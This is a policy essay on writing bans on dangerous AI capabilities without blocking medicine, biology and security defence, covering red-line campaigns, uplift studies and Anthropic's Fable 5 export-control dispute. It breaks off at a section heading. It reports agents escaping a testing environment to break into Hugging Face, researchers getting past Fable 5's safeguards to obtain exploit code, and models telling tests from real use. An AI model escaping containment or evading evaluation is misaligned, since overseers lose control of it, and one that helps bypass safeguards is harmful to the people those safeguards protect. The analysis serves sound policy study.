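# Banning dangerous AI capabilities without banning medicine, biology and security defence

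## What a ban on an AI capability is, and how it can reach too far

A capability ban forbids building, keeping or releasing an AI system that can do a specified task, whatever anyone uses it for. The task might be coaching a novice through growing a dangerous virus, or breaking into a power company's computers without human help. Most law about dangerous tools punishes misuse instead. Anyone may buy a hammer, for example, but attacking someone with it is a crime. A capability ban applies before anyone has done anything wrong, and it restricts well-meaning users as much as everyone else.

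The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, draws much the same distinction. It defines a "red line" as an internationally agreed prohibition on an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Handing nuclear launch authority to a machine is an example of a use. The campaign uses "behaviours" to mean what AI systems can do, and its examples include helping to develop weapons of mass destruction and attacking critical infrastructure.

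People who want to ban a capability itself, and not just its misuse, mostly give two reasons. The first is that some harms are irreversible. Imprisoning someone who released an engineered pathogen doesn't stop it from spreading, and the threat of prison does little to deter people who expect to escape or don't care. The second is that use is hard to police after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can read the requests and refuse some of them. Once it publishes the trained parameters, which makes the model open-weight, anyone can download the model, modify it and run it on their own machine. The company can't see those requests, and lawmakers can't later recall the copies.

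The policing argument seems right, though limited. The irreversibility argument is also strong, but it counts against a ban that delays medicine too, since the death of a patient whose vaccine came a year late is also irreversible. It supports having some ban but doesn't settle how wide the ban should be.

The evidence that current systems are dangerous in the relevant way is suggestive but incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025. The companies' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, but did not show that they would. Security analyses by AI companies also indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. The report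 calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for proof may not get it until a disaster happens.

### The vocabulary

Farmers fertilise wheat with ammonium nitrate, which has also been used in truck bombs. Knowledge, materials and tools are *dual use* when they are useful both for legitimate work and for causing serious harm. So many things are dual use that a drafter learns little from the label alone.

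*Entanglement* is the degree to which removing a harmful capability also removes a beneficial one, because both rest on the same skills. A locksmith who opens a door for a tenant who has lost the key uses the same skills as a burglar, so a college could not stop teaching those skills to burglars and still train locksmiths. A car's top speed is much less entangled with its usefulness, since a manufacturer can cap it at 180 kilometres an hour without affecting everyday driving. How closely vaccine design resembles locksmithing in this respect has to be measured, and the answer may differ between parts of biology.

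*Overbreadth* means that a rule forbids conduct its purpose gives no reason to forbid. A school that bans all sharp objects to prevent attacks also bans the art room's scissors and a diabetic pupil's needles. *Underbreadth* means that a rule fails to forbid conduct its purpose does give reason to forbid. The school's ban has this fault too, because a pupil can still hit someone with a glass bottle. Fixing one fault tends to worsen the other. If the head teacher extends the ban to heavy objects, it will cover glass bottles but also textbooks.

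*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools they could get. A recipe app helps a beginner with no other guidance a lot, a beginner with a good cookbook less, and a trained chef hardly at all. Uplift therefore depends on the user's skill and the other tools available, not just on the app.

Something close to overbreadth has already happened, when restrictions on AI tools hindered a company defending itself during an attack. Agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his company had relied on a Chinese model to help defend itself because that model faced fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, as The Indian Express reported in *AI leaders warn UN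 of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. This is one executive's account of one incident, and it concerns restrictions on existing tools, not an international ban.

### Who is asking for a ban, and what the law is

In late November 2026, after fourteen months of unusually loud calls for some kind of limit, there was still no binding international ban on any AI capability.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines opened that period on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly gathered in New York. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The campaign has since counted over 300 individual signatories. They ask governments for an international agreement on red lines that is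 in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign's listed next steps, however, would only start negotiations by that date, through either a General Assembly resolution inviting them or a statement by willing states launching them.

The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the wording to scientists and diplomats. That is politically sensible, but most of the difficulty is in the wording, as the campaign's own examples show. One would prohibit deploying AI systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction. "Facilitate" has no lower limit, so the ban could cover even a program that translates chemistry papers. The example on cyberattacks is much narrower. It concerns the *uncontrolled release* of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, and it includes finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can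 patch them. That last test compares attack with defence, so it is much closer to what people fear than a test of the ability to find flaws.

The UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, according to *The artificial intelligence we want*, published by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). The panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", by itself or in the hands of malicious users, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva that July, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026).

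The leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" with 22 endorsements on 21 September 2026, two weeks after the UN human rights chief made his own call for red lines, which Stanciuc reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). The signatories want UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. This is the closest any group of governments has come to a rule based on capability, but it is still some way from one. The text proposes that governments meet, not that they prohibit anything, and it names no thresholds and binds nobody. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) listed the United States, China, Britain and France among the absentees. ChannelNews, in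 *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), cautioned that not every absence meant opposition, since Britain preferred to develop standards through the G20, which it chairs in 2027.

The United States has stated its opposition publicly. President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand, and should share good practice while building expertise at home. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, favoured better regulatory frameworks and closer cross-border cooperation.

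At the same meeting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for agreements banning the *use* of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He presented this as a targeted measure that every member could support, and he is probably right. A ban on this use would not restrict a vaccine laboratory's work. By itself it would also change little, since the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its member states to develop such weapons by any means. Most of the proposal's effect would come from the testing and verification he asked for alongside the ban.

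Two more appeals came in November. In Paris on the 9th, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, joined governments in a text that commits developers to disclose known risks and provide ways of interrupting their models. The French presidency gave no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews noted in *International security of the AI* (2026). On the 23rd, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for AI risk management with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the framework's intended contents, which do not include a prohibition: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, transparency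 requirements, independent evaluation, and help for countries that cannot yet do these things.

The summit also created no obligation. Berliner Zeitung, in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, described the closing declaration as a political appeal, not an agreement, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres again spoke of a framework and common baselines for the most advanced systems when he addressed the Security Council the following day. He used the phrase "legally binding instrument" only for lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

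AI weapons are the best available guide to how long a binding rule on AI takes, and a discouraging one. The UN has discussed them since 2013. In November 2026, delegates from more than 120 countries met in Geneva and agreed to keep talking for two more years, The News International reported in *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. The United States, Russia and Israel had already signalled that they would oppose binding rules, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

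Some binding law on AI exists. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, open for signature since September 2024, obliges its parties to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union's AI Act bans certain applications inside the Union. Neither is an international rule against AI systems based on how they can help an attacker. AI companies have their own capability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn parts of it into law.

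Many of the governments whose votes a treaty would need also worry that safety rules could deny them access to AI. In Goldberg's interview *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recalled negotiating the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Developing countries asked her team whether "safety" was a way of keeping the technology from them, and some suspected an AI version of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. She thinks a consensus on safety has been growing since. A ban drafted so broadly that it took biology software away from universities in developing countries would confirm their suspicion.

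### A crude clause, read literally

The clause below is an invented illustration, crude on purpose. No government or campaign has proposed it.

> No State shall permit any AI system capable of significantly assisting biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

The clause bans systems for what they are capable of doing, so the maker's intentions and the users' good record are irrelevant. A tutoring program that teaches virology students how viruses enter cells and how laboratories grow them covers material an attacker would also need. A toxicity predictor estimates how poisonous a molecule is so that chemists can drop bad drug candidates early, but ranking the most toxic molecules first produces a list of promising poisons. A bug finder locates flaws in software so that the maintainers can repair them, but an attacker could use each flaw to break in until it is fixed. Read literally, the clause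 forbids all three tools, and very likely every leading general-purpose chatbot as well.

The word "significantly" might keep the clause from reaching too far if the clause also specified a user and a baseline. Help that is significant for a first-year student may not be significant for a professional, and the answer also depends on whether the comparison is with a search engine, a textbook, or a model anyone can already download. Without a specified user and baseline, whoever enforces the rule decides what counts as significant, and cautious developers will assume the broadest reading.

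Despite its breadth, the clause might still miss a lot. It concerns what a State *permits*, so a government could argue that its own military laboratories fall outside it. It mentions attacks, which don't include accidental releases from a laboratory. An attacker could combine several systems, each adding too little to count as significant. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training, so a system that was below the threshold when a regulator examined it may be above it a year later without anyone training a new one. They also report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so an examiner can miss a dangerous ability. Withdrawing permission for an open-weight model has little practical effect once people have downloaded it.

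Adding exceptions until the complaints stop would be the obvious repair, and a poor one, because a drafter who does not know how the harmful and useful skills relate cannot tell which exceptions would swallow the rule. The work goes better in roughly this order:

1. Measure the overlap. If two abilities are fully entangled, no choice of words will separate them, and the drafter has to look for the separation somewhere else, such as in who gets access.
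2. Define what the rule forbids, in terms that an inspector and a developer would apply in the same way.
3. Write the exemptions, each with a stated purpose and conditions.
4. Choose the technical means. A developer can leave material out of the training data, keep the trained parameters secret, or block particular answers, and these differ a great deal in what else they stop.
5. Decide how to admit users who need the restricted ability, and who checks them.
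6. Arrange supervision for the few kinds of work too dangerous to leave to the people doing them.
7. Test for error by counting the legitimate requests that the rule blocks and the dangerous ones it lets through.
8. Test for legality, including against the human rights of the researchers and patients who bear the cost.
9. Redraft, and set a date for doing it again, because the models will have changed.

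In practice, the steps don't always run in the order listed. If the error count at step seven is high, the drafter may go back to the definition, and if nobody can test the definition, the drafter has reason to return to measurement.

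## Measuring the overlap in biology and chemistry

The ability to "help make a biological or chemical weapon" consists of smaller skills, most of them ordinary, and an AI system can have some without the others. To find out how much medical work a ban would also block, a drafter has to list these skills and ask who else needs each one and what they would lose without it.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, similarly lists each capability of software tools with its beneficial use and its route to misuse. A list of what a person has to be able to do is more useful to a drafter, and five skills cover most of it.

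| Skill | Legitimate work that needs it | What might mark out the dangerous version |
|---|---|---|
| Literature synthesis: finding and combining published results | Treatment guidelines, outbreak response, teaching | Sometimes the topic, often nothing |
| Experimental troubleshooting: working out why a procedure failed | Nearly all laboratory research | Sometimes the organism |
| Sequence or molecule design | Vaccines, enzymes, new drugs | The function the designer wants |
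| Toxicity prediction | Dropping bad drug candidates, checking pesticides | Which end of the ranking the user wants |
| Production planning: getting from a small batch to a large, stable one | Vaccine and medicine manufacturing | The product, and who is making it |

The right-hand column hardly mentions skills at all. It is mostly about targets and purposes, which a developer can't delete from a model.

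Still, a capability ban doesn't have to remove all of these skills. An attacker needs nearly all of them, so removing one would be enough, provided the attacker couldn't get it elsewhere. The drafter is therefore looking for the skill where AI helps attackers most and legitimate users would miss that help least.

### Vaccines and snake venom

A live vaccine contains a living, usually weakened, form of a germ, so its makers have to grow the germ in quantity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about why the company restricts the use of its Fable 5 model for biology, cites live vaccines as the most obvious case in which beneficial and harmful work look alike.

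The troubleshooting and production planning skills needed for weapons and for vaccines overlap almost entirely. A model that can't work out why a virus culture died can't help a vaccine maker fix the problem either. Dangerous and legitimate work are easier to separate by organism. Nobody needs smallpox virus to make a measles vaccine, so a rule could restrict work on certain named agents and leave the others alone. Such a rule helps less when a dangerous agent needs a vaccine. It also doesn't limit general skill, since someone who has learned to grow one virus has a head start with the next.

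Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, involves a different kind of overlap. Cushman and Ondetti describe in *Design of angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors* (1999) how they developed it at the Squibb Institute for Medical Research. In the late 1960s they were studying ACE, an enzyme that produces a hormone which raises blood pressure. Most specialists doubted that the hormone mattered much in human hypertension. A consultant to the institute pointed them to the venom of a Brazilian pit viper, which his laboratory suspected of blocking the enzyme. They isolated the peptides (short chains of amino acids) that blocked ACE, and clinicians gave one to patients. It lowered their blood pressure but didn't work when swallowed.

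Cushman and Ondetti designed captopril as a synthetic molecule much smaller than the venom peptides. They used what they had learned from the peptides about the enzyme's shape, along with an idea from a paper on a similar enzyme. In 1981 captopril became the first drug based on an animal toxin to be approved for human use, according to *From Animal Poisons and Venoms to Medicines*.

The venom's effect on blood pressure makes it dangerous and also made it worth studying. A rule against helping people isolate and characterise toxins would have covered this project near its beginning, when it was basic research on an enzyme of doubtful importance. An exemption for "drug development" might not have applied, because the team had no drug yet. Cushman credits the venom with the first major breakthrough, though somebody might have found captopril without it, since the final design drew so heavily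 on the paper on the other enzyme.

### A drug-design model run in reverse

In chemistry the overlap can be even closer. The best-known demonstration is *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, which Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues published in 2022. Ekins heads Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina. A Swiss arms control conference had invited the company to explain how its technology might be misused. The paper admits that the team had never considered this before.

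The company had a program that proposes new molecules and scores them, always searching for higher scores. In simplified form, the usual score was

*score = predicted activity − predicted toxicity*

and for the experiment the team changed it to

*score = predicted activity + predicted toxicity*

In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that passed the team's threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic.

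*Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* explains that screening out poisonous candidates early makes drug discovery faster and cheaper. But any predictor accurate enough to warn a chemist off the most poisonous molecules is also accurate enough to find them. Making it less accurate for those molecules would remove the warnings that matter most. A ban on only the reversed version, which looks for poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them, would forbid a change of sign that any competent user of the program could make in a minute.

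It may still be possible to separate some medical uses from dangerous ones. A drug chemist needs to know that a molecule is too toxic to pursue, but rarely needs to know which of two such molecules is worse. A company that runs the predictor on its own servers could therefore report every molecule above a certain toxicity simply as "reject". Toxicologists and people developing antidotes would lose detail they need, so they would need another form of access. The limit also wouldn't affect software that people can run and modify themselves, and the published account notes that similar generative software was already openly available.

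The experiment is much weaker evidence about weapons. The team didn't make or test any of the 40,000 molecules, so they are only predictions. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-discovery methods, notes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect the search, but left open whether these particular molecules are toxic. The experiment also had no comparison group, so it didn't measure uplift. The researchers were professionals using their own commercial software, and they didn't try to find out what a chemist could have done without it.

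von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, dismissed the spectre of AI inventing chemical warfare agents, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". This seems right as far as known agents go. Someone who wants a lethal chemical isn't short of names, and the hard parts are making it and handling it without dying. It is a weaker reply where new molecules are concerned, because a regulator who works from a list of known agents won't have them on it.

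### Two studies of uplift

How much AI helps a would-be attacker is a question for experiments with people, and two appeared in February 2026.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a working laboratory in Massachusetts. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, the automated filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without a teacher or a supplied protocol on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had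 produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus widely used in gene therapy. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without (6.6%).

With only nine successes among 153 people, the trial can't show that AI doesn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were far harder than they expected. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

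The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and did so about six days sooner. The chatbot group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In a post-hoc analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that success on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times as likely with AI. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. A post-hoc estimate usually deserves less weight than an outcome registered in advance, but here it is probably the more informative of the two.

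Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested work that people do at a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer design and coding problems, either with or without AI, and most of them did only one. The study had eight sets of tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved.

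This time the effect was large. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. There were few participants, and they knew which condition they were in, but it would be hard to attribute a gap this large to those limitations.

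### Why the studies seem to disagree

Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate, far above the 1.42 from the laboratory. Some of the difference comes from using different measures. Their interval for the 4.16, from 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, while the 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. Going from 5% to 17% multiplies the success rate by about three and a half. Converted to a ratio of success rates, with a 5% starting point, their interval runs from roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which slightly overlaps the laboratory interval.

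What participants had to do with an answer explains more of the difference than the choice of models, since both studies used much the same generation from the same three companies. In the computer study, a correct answer completed the task. A novice could copy it from the chatbot without understanding it, and chatbots working alone often beat the novices who were using them. In the laboratory, participants who had a correct answer still had to do the physical work, including keeping the cells alive. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which makes sense if they needed to see someone do the work properly.

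Novices also struggle to notice when a chatbot is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the chatbots often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used them placed their first orders sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to order the right things.

The measured benefit of AI also depends on what participants already have. Zhang and colleagues found no gain on one of their eight task sets, a long virology design problem, where the group with AI scored 53.4% and the group without it 58.2%. Both groups had been given the key scientific paper. The researchers suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, because participants only had to read the source, not find it. An omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result harder to interpret. If their explanation is right, though, a fair part of the uplift on computer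 tasks comes from finding the right source, and users who already have good help with that, such as from a librarian, would gain less.

The two studies are reasonably consistent. AI made specialist knowledge much easier to get but gave novices rather less help with hands-on laboratory work. Chan and colleagues read the evidence similarly. But the second, more reassuring finding rests mainly on one underpowered trial, which was easier than real life in some respects because the laboratory was already equipped and participants didn't have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

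### What developers now say

Both studies also tested models that were more than a year old by late 2026. Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. Anthropic went further in an August 2026 post, claiming that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. It also said its assessments show that the model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the actor could not find anywhere else.

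It is hard to know how much weight to give this claim. The post gives no study design or numbers, so nobody outside the company can compare the claim with the 1.42, and it doesn't specify how skilled the malicious actor is. Anthropic also has a reputation for caution to maintain. But it launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, expecting to frustrate paying customers, which it would have little reason to do if it thought the risk was imaginary. The claim is probably sincere, and the laboratory trial probably understates what current models can do, though any estimate of how much would be a guess.

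Chan and colleagues also describe a later analysis, which argues that researchers have overstated how much of a barrier hands-on skill is and found that current models can guide a user accurately through a demanding virology procedure. Such guidance would fix one problem for Hong's participants, who often had bad instructions, but the finding doesn't show that a beginner could carry out good instructions.

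### Can the dangerous part be cut out?

People who accept all of this evidence still disagree about whether a ban can be narrow. Some hold that only a tiny, definable part of biology could lead to catastrophe. Much of their case comes from Chan and colleagues, who point out that a new genetic sequence isn't dangerous just because it is new, and that a pathogen capable of large-scale harm would probably need several further traits together, such as spreading efficiently and evading immunity. They want evaluations to focus on capabilities tied to large-scale harm rather than treat everything a biological model generates as equally worrying. Few biologists need to give a pathogen such traits, so a ban on helping with that work would leave nearly all of medicine unaffected.

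Others hold that the decisive skills are general laboratory competence, which nobody can remove from a model without ruining it for everyone else. The laboratory trial supports their view. Hong and colleagues designed it to model a dangerous workflow, but students learn every task in it for legitimate reasons. The clearest gain from AI came in cell culture, which is among the most ordinary laboratory work.

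The two sides are partly talking about different things, since the first describes the attacker's goal and the second the means of reaching it. A short list of forbidden goals is easy to write, but it only protects people if attackers lack knowledge specific to those goals, which depends on who the attackers are. A beginner also lacks general skills, such as keeping cells alive, and a model stripped of its most dangerous knowledge could still teach those. A trained microbiologist already has the general skills and is more likely to lack specialised knowledge, so a narrow restriction has a better chance of working. This is a problem for drafters because both studies above tested novices. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers.

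An experiment with three groups could do much to settle the matter. One group would have only the internet, one would also have a full model, and one would have a model from which the developer had removed the narrow dangerous knowledge. Each group would attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous work and a neighbouring legitimate task, such as developing a vaccine. If the third group did no better than the internet group on the stand-in but matched the full-model group on the vaccine task, the dangerous knowledge would be separable. If it matched the full-model group on both, the removed knowledge was not what limited performance, as the second camp predicts. If it did badly on both, the skills are entangled. Neither of the February studies included a group like the third, and a useful experiment would have to test trained people as well as beginners.

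The evidence so far is fragmentary. Chan and colleagues describe a technique for removing hazardous knowledge that lowered a model's scores on a test of that knowledge while largely preserving its general abilities. This favours the first camp, but only slightly. The test is a written one, and they caution that a lower score doesn't prove the capability is gone. General abilities are also the wrong thing to check, because a model could still be good at algebra and French but have become useless to a virologist.

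Anthropic's own restrictions suggest the opposite. In August it changed them so that far more questions about health, coursework and clinical care reach Fable 5. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, and the company concedes that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding a way to tell a vaccine developer's request from an attacker's, but it hasn't yet found one it trusts. It plans to decide professional researchers' access based on who is asking.

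## Separating attack from defence in computer security

A beginner who gets a correct answer about virology from a chatbot still has to keep cells alive in a lab. Attackers in computer security face fewer practical obstacles, because the answer can be a working program. But defenders also have an advantage over doctors, because once someone finds a flaw in a program, its makers can often fix it and send the fix to every user within days. A restriction that slows down the people looking for flaws also delays these fixes.

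### From a flaw to an attack

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is the code or procedure that uses it. The table breaks an attack into five steps. Its right-hand column simplifies the policy that Anthropic set out for Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

| Step | What defenders use it for | Policy for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Repairing their own software, warning other people about theirs | Allow if other models could find it, otherwise block |
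| Proving that the flaw is exploitable | Deciding which repairs are urgent, checking that a repair worked | Block if it means writing an exploit |
| Building a dependable exploit | Testing a client's defences | Block |
| Breaking in and moving through a network | Testing a client's defences, with the client's permission | Block |
| Stealing, encrypting or destroying data | Occasionally, rehearsing for a real attack | Block |

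Defenders have some use for every step of an attack. Anthropic concedes that they regularly practise some of the techniques it prohibits outright, such as evading detection and copying data out of a network. It prohibits these techniques anyway because they help attackers far more than defenders.

The most awkward step for a drafter is the one from finding a flaw to proving that it matters. Suppose an automated scanner reports 400 possible flaws in a hospital's booking system, which three programmers maintain. Many will be false alarms, and others will be in code that no outsider can reach. A working demonstration shows which flaws are real. It also helps a stranger who reports a flaw convince the people who have to fix it. If the demonstration still works after the repair, the programmers know that the repair has failed.

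How much work it takes to exploit a flaw after finding it depends on the flaw. Some websites show each customer's invoice at an address that ends in the invoice number. If the site never checks who is asking, anyone can change the number and read someone else's invoice, and whoever discovers this has already exploited it. By contrast, turning a flaw that crashes a program into control of the machine can take an expert weeks. A rule that permits finding flaws but forbids exploiting them would therefore work fairly well for the crash and hardly at all for the invoices.

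Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one and use the changes to locate the flaw. This puts people who haven't installed the patch in more danger. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its Mythos model needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. This was a developer's own test of one flaw, so it is weak evidence of the average time. But many organisations take weeks to install a patch, so even an exploit that took a few days to write would often be ready before they had installed it.

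Companies have to send users the repairs for security flaws, so attackers can study the repairs to learn what the flaws are. A ban only on discovering unknown flaws would therefore leave attackers free to use AI to exploit known ones. Anthropic gives this as its reason for blocking the automatic generation of exploits.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but its safety classifiers diverted cybersecurity requests to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting the model that unlocks a range of forbidden behaviour, in over 1,000 hours of testing.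 It added that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around part of the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on Friday 12 June to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

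On 26 June Lutnick exempted a set of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. His department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, ending a shutdown of nearly three weeks.

The government published neither the order nor a full explanation when it acted. The best evidence of its reasons is a copy of Lutnick's letter seen by Reuters. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Freifeld and Shepardson reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Anthropic argued in calls with the White House that other available models could easily do the same. Fortune (2026) reported that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

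Anthropic later tested its claim about other models. It reported that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, even the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no extra capability. But Anthropic was checking its own claim, and it had a commercial interest in the result because it wanted to get a product back on the market.

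Katie Moussouris offered some outside support in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She runs a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports and sits on an advisory committee to the Commerce Department. Anthropic had privately shown her the research, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She thought the researchers had mostly got the model to do ordinary defensive work: finding bugs, fixing them and testing the fixes. She argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

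More than 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter against the controls. They wrote that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", as CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported. The letter is better evidence about what security professionals need than about the bypass because, according to Moussouris, her fellow signatories hadn't read the research.

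Anthropic is probably right that this bypass exposed nothing special. But the government could have raised a broader concern that applies even if the first bypass was trivial. If researchers got past part of the safeguards within days of the launch, and a British institute was making progress on a more serious attack, then someone with the resources of an intelligence service might get much further.

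Even if the worry was justified, the order was too broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds some basis in the public record for a concern about foreign military intelligence, but no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. The order also covered every use of the models, so a foreign accountant lost help with spreadsheets because the same model could be used to attack software. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

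CyberScoop noted that the order didn't cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help with finding and patching flaws. The order also couldn't affect foreign models such as Kimi. It was therefore both too broad and too narrow, and extending it to more American companies would have only partly fixed the narrowness.

Using export law also raised a legal problem, which would also affect any capability ban based on it. Anthropic's customers use the model remotely and never receive a copy. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department said that this kind of remote access is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it.

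Nobody outside the government can be sure that security was the only motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* said it wasn't clear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that export limits on advanced models may sometimes be warranted, objected that this one lacked clear rules and consistent standards. In a letter dated 18 June, members of Congress asked Commerce for the directive's legal authority and factual basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

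The controls ended in a negotiated settlement. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quoted Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reported that the company agreed to notify the government of malicious activity involving its models, and that Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement.

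Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. This partly supports Moussouris's warning two weeks earlier that any attempted fix would only weaken the model for defence. By Anthropic's own account, the classifier makes the model less useful to programmers while blocking something that much weaker models could already do.

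### How Anthropic's line moved

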